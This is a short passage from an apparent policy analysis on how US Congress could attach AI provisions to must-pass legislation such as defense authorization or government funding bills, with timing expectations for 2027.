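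Supporters could attach any of these provisions to a must-pass bill. The annual defense act for 2026 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks passed in a government funding bill. If Congress extends government funding into February or March 2027, as Senator Rounds expected, the next funding bill will be one of the new Congress's first chances to pass an AI provision this way. Legislation responding to an incident in April might have to wait until the autumn.
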